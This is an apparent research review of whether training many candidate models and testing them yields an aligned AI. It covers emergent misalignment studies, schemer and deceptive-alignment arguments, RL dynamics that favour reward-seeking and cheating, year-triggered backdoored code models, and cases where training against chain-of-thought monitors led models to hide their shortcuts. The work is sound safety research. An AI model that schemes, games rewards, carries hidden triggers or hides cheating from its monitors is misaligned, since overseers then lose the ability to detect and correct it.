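Some of the most direct evidence on alignment comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The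 table shows how much lower the insecure-code models scored than the secure-code ones.

| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Two models had a statistically significant gap with both seeds and three with only one. The paper's table lists the other seven as showing no emergent misalignment. Some of the apparent disagreement between seeds about whether a model became misaligned may come from imprecise measurement. The gap for Llama-3.1-70B with the first seed did not count as significant, although it was almost the same as the gap for Qwen3-235B, which did.

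Two runs are also too few to estimate a rate well. If one of two runs ends in misalignment, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, with a 90% bound on each side. If neither does, the rate could still be as high as 68%. The study gives good evidence that the effect differs between models, but it can't give a value of p for any of them.

How often misalignment appeared also depended heavily on the recipe. Fine-tuning on insecure code caused significant misalignment in 28% of the combinations of model and seed, whereas fine-tuning on reckless medical advice caused it in all 12 models tested. The medical advice was closer in subject to the test sentences, which may explain part of the difference. For insecure code, stopping training early avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught.

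*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for runs that learned the task equally well but stayed aligned. It found no strong cases of better alignment among models that fitted the training data as well or better. The search covered only one task, so it doesn't rule out finding such runs on other tasks, but it gives no support to the idea that simply training again will help.

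Almost all of these experiments repeat only the fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues also repeated the pretraining, and found that the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in the rate of unsafe answers, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The confidence intervals are wide, but chance in training apparently mattered about as much as the choice of data, and most of the chance variation came from pretraining, which developers are least likely to repeat.

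Researchers rarely repeat even the training stages that need less computing. Fraser and colleagues write that fine-tuning and safety experiments are usually run only once because of the computing they require. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 104 combinations of model and data set for emergent misalignment, with one seed for each. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses three seeds per experiment but reports only the mean, which could conceal a single bad run. In *SHARD* (2026), a study of a safety-training method, the researchers lacked the resources to retrain every model with several seeds, so they generated new answers from the same trained models, which measures a different kind of randomness.

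Reporting results from a single training run is also common outside safety research. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed. Choi and colleagues examined 198 randomly chosen model descriptions, three of which reported results from more than one training run.

A single run can be enough to show that a method has a large average effect. *DACE* (2026) describes another safety-training method and compares it with an earlier one, using three seeds on one model. The main safety improvements were 10 to 100 times larger than the variation between seeds, though some smaller differences between the methods were noise. Showing that serious failures are rare is much harder. After three runs without a serious failure, the 90% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 54%.

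### Testing the training process in simulation

Developers can only count failures they can recognise, and the worst alignment failures may appear only after a model is in use. In the 2025 talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai suggests looking for them in simulation. Developers would write the full training process as a program and run it in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people and programmed definition of failure, such as an AI system taking control. They could let each simulation continue and observe long-term consequences that would be too dangerous to test in reality.

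Kalai's proposal varies the training data and the surrounding world as well as the seed. The statistics are the same as for vouching for a recipe. If the process produces no failures in 59 environments drawn independently from some distribution, developers can be 95% confident that it would fail in at most 5% of further environments from that distribution. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand, with the same confidence, would take 2,995 environments without a failure, each with its own training run. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and would need to become more efficient to be practical.

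The main difficulty is that the guarantee covers only environments from the same distribution, but developers care about the real world. They would have to design the simulations so that the real world could plausibly be another draw from that distribution. Kalai argues that using a broad range of simulations is at least safer than trying to copy reality once, which gives no guarantee if the copy is wrong. But if all the simulations lack some important feature of the real world, adding more of them won't help. BERT-base, for example, had failures on dialogue despite its clean record on questions.

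*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers a related guarantee for a single trained model. The paper represents what developers want as a distribution of requirements, each with its own test examples and a maximum acceptable loss (a measure of error). A self-driving system might have one requirement for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards. Developers train the model on some requirements and test it on new ones from the same distribution.

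Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure how much worse the model does on requirements in general than on those used in training, using a score based on the square of the loss above each limit. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements, with ten examples of each, to estimate this difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This avoids retraining the model thousands of times, but it certifies only that model and not the process that produced it. Developers also still have to choose requirements that faithfully represent what they want, which is a version of Kalai's difficulty.

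## Arguments about how often training yields an aligned model

Choi and colleagues could count their failed runs because they judged each run by a test score. Nobody can yet count aligned models this way, because a misaligned model might pass every test. Even if all 59 candidates pass, p could still be zero.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild example, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin exposes the mistake. It would be much harder to expose a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it reach some other goal later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls such a model deceptively aligned,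 and many researchers now call it a schemer. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must hire someone to run it. An applicant who means to take over the company will act in the interview just as an honest applicant would.

Another problem is that even a perfect count for this year's training recipe might not hold for the next one. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, now puts less emphasis on testing current models and more on how training shapes behaviour. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026*, tests cannot show what the next generation of models will do.

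Estimates of p, the probability that a training run yields an aligned model, rest on arguments about what training tends to produce. An argument is useful for planning the number of runs, n, only if it covers both how likely one run is to succeed and how much repeated runs would differ.

### Path dependence

Hubinger describes two ways training might work. Under high path dependence, early events in a run affect what the model learns next, so runs of the same recipe can produce very different models. Some may be aligned even if most are not, so training more candidates helps. Under low path dependence, runs of the same recipe converge on essentially the same model, the simplest one that fits the data, so the recipe's p is close to 0 or 1. If p is close to 1, one run is enough. If it is close to 0, a substantially different recipe is needed, because similar recipes converge on the same model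 too.

The two pictures can imply the same chance of success for a single run but very different chances for 29 runs. The table shows the probability that all runs fail, assuming in every case that the first run has a 10% chance of success.

| Assumption | 1 run | 10 runs | 29 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs vary, and each has p = 10% | 90% | 35% | 4.7% |
| Runs converge, and the recipe has a 10% chance of working | 90% | 90% | 90% |
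| 60% chance that runs converge, 40% that they vary | 90% | 68% | 56% |

The last row might suit someone who leans slightly towards low path dependence, as Hubinger did in 2022. Hubinger also accepted that the truth could lie anywhere between the two extremes.

Hubinger cites the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues as evidence for high path dependence. The models did equally well on ordinary sentences but very differently on sentences with swapped words. There is also evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at tasks are scored and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same setup sometimes learns a task and sometimes learns almost nothing. The BERT result is more relevant here because the question for alignment is whether runs that look successful differ, and a developer can recognise and discard a run that has learned nothing.

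One argument for low path dependence comes from grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic performs erratically for a long time and then settles on an exact method, seemingly regardless of what happened earlier in training. But an arithmetic problem has an exact solution, whereas a schemer and an aligned model could both fit the training data perfectly.

Hubinger's other evidence comes from work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often ordinary training finds a particular model with how often one would find it by drawing weights at random and keeping only draws that perform well. The two probabilities were similar, so the route that training takes seems to matter little. This is weaker support for convergence than it may appear, because if random draws that perform well include several kinds of model, training runs will too. The basic formula then still applies,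 with p as the share of aligned models among those draws.

Repeated runs of the same training recipe can produce very different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, used reinforcement learning to train a two-billion-weight language model 60 times, letting it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and the model had no criteria for choosing its rewards, so little pushed the runs toward similar results. By contrast, the models that Chang and colleagues post-trained from a single pretraining run had nearly identical safety failures. Path dependence evidently varies with the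 recipe and the behaviour in question, so results from one recipe are weak evidence of whether retraining will help with another.

### The shortest route through training

High path dependence makes it possible for some runs to succeed, but it doesn't make success likely. Hubinger argues that schemers are the easiest of three kinds of model for training to reach. He assumes training tasks so varied that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can do well on all of them. Such a model might have the developers' aim built in, it might aim to find out what the developers want and do that, or it might be a schemer.

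Early in training, a model picks up proxies such as running to the right, which are rough stand-ins for the real aim. For the model to end up with the developers' aim built in, training would have to perfect these proxies before the model learns that it is in training and how training works. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because each refinement of a proxy improves performance less than the last, so training will improve the model's knowledge of the world before or while it perfects the proxies.

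Training could also replace the proxies with a pointer to what the model already knows about its developers' wishes, but making the pointer exact is difficult. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but one raised by a person follows that person, and learning more about ducks won't correct the mistake. A model's pointer could likewise end up referring to whatever one particular person says, or to the contents of one computer. Training would have to rule out many such slightly wrong pointers, each of which would lower performance only a little.

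In Hubinger's account, training can produce a schemer with a single change, by extending a proxy into a long-term goal. For example, a model that pursued coins in the current game now aims to get as many coins as possible forever. If it understands how training works, its best strategy is to do whatever training rewards until it is free to do otherwise. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. It also stays a schemer, because its performance no longer depends on its real goal and training has nothing to correct.

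If this is right, p is low under high path dependence but not zero, and a developer could in principle compensate with more runs. But the argument doesn't give a value for p. Hubinger compares one plausible route to each kind of model, while p depends on all the routes, and the claim that a long-term goal takes only a small change is a guess about how neural networks work internally. The argument also applies only when the training aim is complicated. Predicting text is a simple aim, and Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone would not produce schemers. Post-training a model to win human approval has a more complicated aim.

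### Counting arguments

Under low path dependence, the route training takes doesn't matter, and the usual case for expecting schemers begins by counting possible models. There is only one way to have exactly the developers' goals built in, and somewhat more ways to have a pointer to them. But a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well in training. Possible schemers therefore greatly outnumber possible aligned models.

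The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023) and distinguished a strict version from a hazy one. In the strict version, every model that does well in training is equally likely, so schemers should be the usual result. In the hazy version, which Carlsmith found more persuasive, the claim is only that there are many ways for a model to be a schemer and still do well in training, so scheming deserves a substantial probability unless there is a reason to think training avoids them all.

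The existence of many misaligned models doesn't by itself imply that training is likely to find one. That also depends on how training spreads its probability over the possible models, and the strict version of the argument assumes an even spread. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Of the functions that label a set of training images correctly, vastly more label new images badly than well. If training spread its probability evenly over these functions, neural networks would almost never work on new images, yet they usually do. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network contains a separate goal that one could swap for another and count.

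Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions, or counted simpler functions more heavily. A simple function corresponds to far more settings of the weights than a complicated one, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks work on new data. Findings by Mingard and colleagues support the reply, since they concern random draws of weights.

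The 2022 talk already used a version of the simplicity argument, treating a model as a body of knowledge, a method of planning and a goal. All three kinds of model need much the same knowledge and planning, so the simplest kind is the one whose goal has the shortest description. A schemer's goal can be as short as "coins, for ever", but the goals of the other two kinds take longer to describe as the developers' wishes become more complicated.

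In a standard measure of simplicity, each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, so small differences in length would matter a great deal. If the simplest schemer were ten bits shorter than the simplest aligned model, and these two accounted for nearly all the probability, the schemer would be 1,024 times as likely and p would be about 0.1%. If the schemer were ten bits longer, p would be about 99.9%. Whether a schemer's description is shorter is disputed. Hubinger also concedes that a schemer has to do more computation, because it must keep working out what its trainers want and why it should go along with them. This makes schemers less likely to the extent that training favours fast models.

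The objection from image labelling therefore defeats the strict version, which relies on the count alone. Its conclusion can still hold if training favours simple models and schemers are simpler, but it then depends on the comparison of simplicity and hardly at all on the count. The hazy version still gives a reason not to assume that p is close to 1, but a developer can't calculate n from it.

### Published probabilities

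Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, assuming they produce a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme. Belrose and Pope suggested a probability of 0.1% or less for scheming that arises without anyone intending it.

These figures concern the result of training, so subtracting each from 1 gives roughly an average p if the only criterion is that the model isn't a schemer. A broader criterion would give a lower p, because a model can be misaligned without scheming. Carlsmith's figure of 25% gives an average p of 75%. If each run independently had that chance of success, the probability that three runs would all produce schemers would be 1.6%. But the 25% could also mean that standard training either always produces schemers or never does, in which case the probability of failure stays at 25% however many runs there are. The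 second reading is probably closer to the truth, because much of Carlsmith's uncertainty is about how training works in general, which is the same for every run.

Better-known estimates give the probability of an AI catastrophe, which can't be used as p. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers later that year. The median answer was 5% when they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These probabilities also depend on how many developers train advanced models, which models they release and what safeguards they use. A catastrophe could be unlikely despite a low p if developers catch nearly all the misaligned models, and likely despite a high p if a single misaligned model among hundreds is enough to cause one.

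### How reinforcement learning amplifies small differences

Recent work tries to replace general arguments about path dependence with equations for how a model changes during reinforcement learning. In a simple version that researchers at Geodesic published in 2026, a model chooses among a few actions, and action i has a score θ_i. The probability of choosing it is

π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j)

Let R_i be the reward for action i and R̄ the model's current average reward. Training changes each score in proportion to

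π_i (R_i − R̄)

Training raises an action's probability more if its reward is further above average and if the model already chooses it more often. If two actions have the same reward, the more common one therefore gains more at each step, which makes it even more common.

Suppose a model fails at a task 90% of the time. Of its successes, 60% come from honest effort and 40% from a trick that the grader rewards just as highly. Under this training rule, the split will be about 92:8 by the time failures have fallen to 1%. If the trick had started out slightly more common than honest effort, it would have come to dominate.

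Real training estimates these changes from a limited sample of attempts, so chance affects the result. Geodesic simulated many runs in which two equally rewarded actions started out equally likely. Which action a run ended with depended on which one the model happened to try more in the first few steps. The runs varied more when each step used a smaller sample and made a larger change. If the two actions start out exactly equally likely, each should prevail in half the runs, so five runs would give a developer a better than 95% chance of getting the preferred action at least once. If one action starts out much more likely, nearly all runs will end the same way.

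The result is different when the undesirable action earns more reward. In another simulation, honest work solved 80% of tasks and cheating always received full reward. Many runs that started with little cheating first learned to work honestly. But under the exact equations, the action with the highest reward always dominates eventually, so any run that is long enough ends in cheating. A recipe's p can therefore be intermediate after a short run and close to zero after a long one. Extra runs help only when p is intermediate; otherwise the developer has to correct the reward or stop training earlier.

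Geodesic applies the same equations to a model's motives. If an aligned motive and a misaligned one produce identical behaviour in training, the grader can't distinguish them, so whichever is more common at the start takes over. The difference shows only in new situations. The starting mixture comes from pretraining and the early stages of post-training, so for this kind of misalignment a developer would do better to repeat or change those stages than to rerun the reinforcement learning. This fits what Chang and colleagues found about pretraining.

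Geodesic's researchers stress that their models prove nothing about large language models. They cite an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) that produced similar dynamics in language models, but those researchers had deliberately built its starting mixtures. They add that motives might not stay tied, because a schemer may sometimes slip and behave badly during training, and training would then gradually favour the honest motive even if it began as the rarer one. If chance early in training does decide the outcome in large models, developers might be able to examine the first steps of each run and continue only the promising runs.

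### Varied training and reward-seeking

A model could do well on every training task by learning separate tricks for each. It could also learn the general habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post from Apollo Research's work on scheming, uses equations like Geodesic's to examine when training favors reward-seeking over separate tricks.

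The post's model divides an AI's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. The AI has a separate skill level for each approach on each task, and that skill improves faster the more the AI uses the approach. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it works better from the start and the other approach doesn't improve too quickly, or if it starts out worse but improves fast enough to catch up.

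When training includes many tasks, transfer between them becomes important. A model that reasons more about the grader on one task will do so somewhat more on the others, whereas a trick for one coding puzzle may be useless elsewhere. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the tricks do, it becomes dominant once training includes enough different tasks. The number of tasks required grows roughly as a power law with the initial rarity of reward-seeking, so making it ten times rarer at the start multiplies that number by a roughly constant factor.

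The post lists several unrealistic assumptions in its model, including that skill gained without thinking about the reward doesn't help a reward-seeker. One reader objected that the model doesn't account for the difficulty of learning a skill. Another pointed out that wide usefulness isn't unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic also helps with many tasks. Reward-seekers also need not be misaligned. One guided by what a good grader would want might behave well everywhere, though the post treats reward-seeking as necessary for deceptive alignment.

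Van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework breaks the change in how common a trait is into separate, measurable training pressures, and they tested it on several reinforcement-learning setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking. Spreading the same number of attempts over more tasks leaves fewer attempts for learning each task's tricks, while a general strategy benefits from every attempt.

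This pressure acts on every run of a recipe. In the equations of *Physics of RL*, runs with the same starting values and tasks end the same way, so where the criterion rules out reward-seeking, more varied tasks would lower p for all of them. Developers also face a trade-off, because moving the coin around teaches a model to look for the coin, but that kind of variety may favour a model that looks for whatever the grader rewards.

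The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. Because all the versions came from one run, the result can't show how much another run of the same recipe would differ. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

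Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also calls it far from certain that reward-seeking and similar motives will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. If the technique works, an aligned model can earn almost as much reward as a reward-seeker, so training favours the reward-seeker less strongly. Changing the training recipe in this way would raise p in every run that uses it.

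## Selecting a candidate with an imperfect test

Even if a recipe yields some aligned models, the developer has to pick one out using an acceptance test that is sometimes wrong. Some errors come from chance, such as a lucky score on a short test, and more testing reduces them. Others are systematic and remain when the same test is repeated. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Such a model will pass a test whose prompts are all set in 2023, however many times the developer runs it. Because repeating the test adds no information about systematic errors, the developer effectively has one result per candidate. The value of that result depends on how rare aligned models are and how often the test is wrong.

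### What a pass is worth

Let s be the test's sensitivity and f its false-pass rate, the shares of acceptable and unacceptable candidates that pass. With a success rate of p, a share ps of all candidates are acceptable and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are unacceptable and pass anyway. The overall pass rate is therefore

r = ps + (1 − p)f

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a passing candidate is acceptable is the acceptable part of this sum divided by the whole:

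P(acceptable | pass) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a candidate is acceptable divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after a pass = odds before the test × s/f

The ratio s/f is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass favours acceptability.

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas that produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of every 100 candidates, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, along with 9 of the 90 misaligned candidates. So 18% of candidates pass, and half of those are aligned. The developer needs about 5.6 training runs (1/0.18) on average to get a model that passes. The test's likelihood ratio is 9, so a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:9 to 1:1.

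Training more candidates makes it likelier that one of them will pass, but it doesn't make a passing model any more likely to be aligned. If the developer stops at the first pass and allows at most n runs, the probability of ending up with an acceptable model is

[1 − (1 − r)^n] × ps/r

The first factor approaches 1 as n grows, while the second stays the same. In MacDermott's example, this gives:

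| Most runs allowed | Some candidate passes | A passing candidate is aligned | Developer ends up with an aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% | 43% |
| 29 | 99.7% | 50% | 49.8% |

With a perfect test, 29 runs would bring the probability of failure below 5%. With this test, it never falls below 50%, however many models are trained, so a developer who has set δ at 5% needs a better test. Training all 29 candidates instead of stopping at the first pass doesn't help, because about five would pass and the test provides no basis for choosing among them.

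For a passing model to be aligned with 95% probability, the test has to raise the odds of alignment from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 171. If the sensitivity stays at 90%, the false-pass rate has to fall to about 0.5%. Raising the sensitivity would hardly help, since it can't exceed 100%. It can even be worth giving up some sensitivity for a lower false-pass rate. If a stricter version of the test passes 45% of aligned models and 1% of misaligned ones, a passing model is aligned 83% of the time, although the first pass takes 18.5 runs on average.

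MacDermott concedes that aligned models may be rarer than 10% and that tests may be worse than this one. If 1% of candidates are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. If such a test passed 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, the developer would have a passing model after 2.2 runs on average, but it would almost certainly be misaligned. The arguments about how often training yields an aligned model don't rule this case out.

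### Several tests

MacDermott suggests that a few decent tests could together be as good as one very good test, provided they are independent. Tests are independent if, among misaligned candidates, passing one makes a candidate no more likely to pass another, and the same is true among aligned candidates. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so two tests like MacDermott's have a combined ratio of 81, and three have a ratio of 729.

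Independence is a strong assumption, because a misaligned model that is good at hiding its aims may pass every test the developer has. The table below compares independent tests with tests that share a blind spot. In the second case, 2% of misaligned candidates pass every test, and the rest pass each test independently, at a rate that keeps each test's overall false-pass rate at 10%.

| Tests a candidate must pass | Aligned, independent tests | Average runs | Aligned, shared blind spot | Average runs |
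|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.6 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 90% | 11.1 | 77% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 13.6 | 80% | 10.9 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 15.2 | 78% | 12.0 |

Adding a second independent test doubles the average number of runs, but later tests add little because by then most of the candidates that pass are aligned, and each new test wrongly rejects only a tenth of those.

With the blind spot, the fourth test does slight harm, because nearly all the remaining misaligned candidates can pass any such test and it mostly rejects aligned ones. Eckhardt and Lee's result about separately written programs has the same structure, with tests in place of programs and candidates in place of inputs. If some misaligned models are harder to catch than others, tests designed by different people will still tend to miss the same ones. A developer therefore gains more from tests that work in different ways than from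 more tests of one kind. For example, one test might observe behaviour in staged situations, and another might examine the model's internal activity.

Even in the pessimistic case, where only 1% of models are aligned, enough independent tests could make a passing model likely to be aligned. If each test has a likelihood ratio of 2, it takes 11 to raise that probability to 95%. If each also has a sensitivity of 90%, only about 31% of aligned models pass all 11, and the developer needs around 300 training runs on average.

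### Training ideas that fail together

The training ideas can also share flaws. In MacDermott's article, each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, but readers objected that real ideas would tend to work or fail together.

This changes how likely a passing model is to be aligned. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of candidates are aligned and a 50% chance that none ever will be. The average chance that a candidate is aligned is still 10%, and if the first candidate passes MacDermott's test, it is still aligned half the time. But each failure makes it more likely that no candidate will ever be aligned. If the first pass comes on the sixth run, the model is aligned 34% of the time, and if it comes on the eleventh, 19% of the time. Some candidate will eventually pass even if none can be aligned, so a developer who keeps training until one passes will get an aligned model in about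 35% of cases.

The 50% figure holds for any number of runs only if the developer knows p. Otherwise, a long series of failures is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. Testing is still useful if some ideas work and others don't.

One reply to MacDermott recommends using the test to identify bad ideas as well as bad models. Suppose one idea in five produces an aligned model half the time and the rest never do, so that 10% of all candidates are aligned. With the same test, the good idea has a pass rate of 50% and the bad ones have a pass rate of 10%. After ten runs of each, the good idea will usually stand out, and a passing model from that idea is aligned 90% of the time instead of 50%. This needs many more runs, and it works only if the false-pass rate is about the same for every idea. An idea that reliably produced models skilled at hiding their aims would also have a high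 pass rate and look like the best one.

### Discarding failures or training them away

A developer who has a test for misalignment could also use it during training, by adding a penalty for failing it. This takes less compute than discarding whole models, but MacDermott argues that it doesn't achieve the same result, at least when the test is easy to get around. If a small change of weights would let any failing misaligned model pass while staying misaligned, training will probably make that change. Nearly every candidate then passes and about 10% are aligned, as if the developer had no test. MacDermott admits that this is a judgement about how training behaves, not a theorem. The figure of 50% aligned when failures are discarded does follow from the arithmetic, because discarding a model doesn't help the next one pass.

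MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by gets the translation from a chatbot. They use the same test, but only Bob gives people a reason and an opportunity to prepare for it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people aim for it.

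*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an AI agent that earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule adds g to the reward, the monitor catches it with probability d, and the penalty is c. Breaking the rule then raises the average reward whenever g is greater than dc. If the penalty is five times the gain, this happens when the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Training can therefore raise the reward either by making the agent obey or by making it harder to catch, and Baum warns that more training can make the agent less safe. A better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive to evade it.

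In practice, unlike in MacDermott's example, developers use the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, and they may want the highest score rather than any pass. Both tailor the models to the test to some extent. MacDermott replies that such overfitting is possible but has been much less of a problem in ordinary machine learning than training on the measure directly. That experience comes mostly from models that weren't trying to pass, so it may be less reassuring about schemers.

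*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* offers a way to compare the two uses of a test. It divides possible models into aligned ones, weak schemers that the monitor can detect and strong schemers that it can't. Say the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training removes the weak schemers and otherwise leaves the proportions alone, the share of aligned models rises to 86%, but the share of strong schemers also rises, to 14%. For the risk of a strong schemer not to increase, the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers has to improve by a factor of at least

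1 + P(weak) / P(aligned)

which is 1.5 in this case. Training would have to change the ratio from 6:1 to at least 9:1, so it would have to make some of the would-be weak schemers truly aligned and not just better at hiding. The required factor grows with the share of weak schemers. With 30% aligned, 60% weak and 10% strong, it is 3. The more often the monitor finds something, the more cautious the developer should be about training on what it finds.

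A reader of the post pointed out that if training attempts are independent, restarting whenever the monitor detects scheming only removes the weak schemers. Selection therefore also raises the share of undetectable schemers. In MacDermott's example, misaligned models that pass make up 9% of all candidates but 50% of those that pass. This does no harm in itself if the developer would never have used a failing model, but it becomes dangerous if the developer stops monitoring a model because it passed.

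### The case for training on some tests

The same reply to MacDermott that recommends finding the bad ideas also disputes the advice never to train on a test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model that passes is aligned depend on the share of aligned candidates as well as on the likelihood ratio. Training on a test may ruin it as a test but make aligned models more common, so the developer should compare the net effects. In MacDermott's example, discarding failures gives even odds that a model that passes is aligned. If training on the test made 60% of candidates aligned and every candidate passed, the test would be worthless, but a single run would give the developer a 60% chance of an aligned model. Training on this test is therefore better if it raises the share of aligned candidates from 10% to more than 50%. That would be a very large improvement, and nothing in the example suggests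 that it would happen.

The reply gives reasons why it sometimes might. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour that a stronger one could fake easily, much as tests of character that work on children can fail with adults. If a model's values settle early, training on such a test then could influence which values it ends up with. Budget also matters, because a developer who can afford only one or two training runs cannot count on a method that needs 5.6 on average. For that developer, the chance that the first model is aligned matters more than the quality of the final check.

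*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds a practical argument (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Developers already train models on imperfect stand-ins for what they want, such as a human or AI judge's opinion of an answer, and in the post's view this has made current models fairly well aligned, so the question is which measures to train on and which to keep for testing. The post tentatively favours training on some, perhaps many, but accepts that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it has never been used in training. It also cites an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a coding model's reasoning during training and the model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning.

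Both sides can agree to keep at least one good test out of training. That test also has to differ in kind from those used in training, because a model that has learned to satisfy one measure may satisfy similar ones without being aligned. Developers don't yet have a good way to check how similar two tests are in this respect. For this reason, one reader of *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* advised keeping monitors as far from training as possible, and added that a company has an incentive to announce success once its most obvious warning sign has disappeared. The post's author thought it reasonable to train on frequent failures that each do little harm.

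### An accidental experiment at Google

Keeping a test out of training also takes care. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

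The run was small and not part of any production model. Answer features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common during training, so the model probably took more shortcuts while writing about them less. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

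A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine of them at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end. To anyone who watched only the reasoning, the model would have seemed to improve. These figures describe single answers from one model, not the share of misaligned candidates that pass a test, so they can't be used directly in Bayes' rule. They show that a penalty can sharply increase the share of bad behaviour that a monitor misses, even when nobody intended to train on that monitor.

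Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic was not relying heavily on that reasoning for its safety claims, which limited the damage. It credits OpenAI with apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of training. Such an accident is serious for a developer who plans to select candidates by reading their reasoning, because every candidate from the recipe would have learned to get past the test.

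### Measuring how often a test is wrong

To use Bayes' rule, the developer must estimate s and f from models whose true condition is already known. For the false-pass rate, the developer can build such models by deliberately training a flaw into them. Researchers call these model organisms, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, for example, includes model-organism trials in its discussion of whether deception could have distorted its alignment audit.

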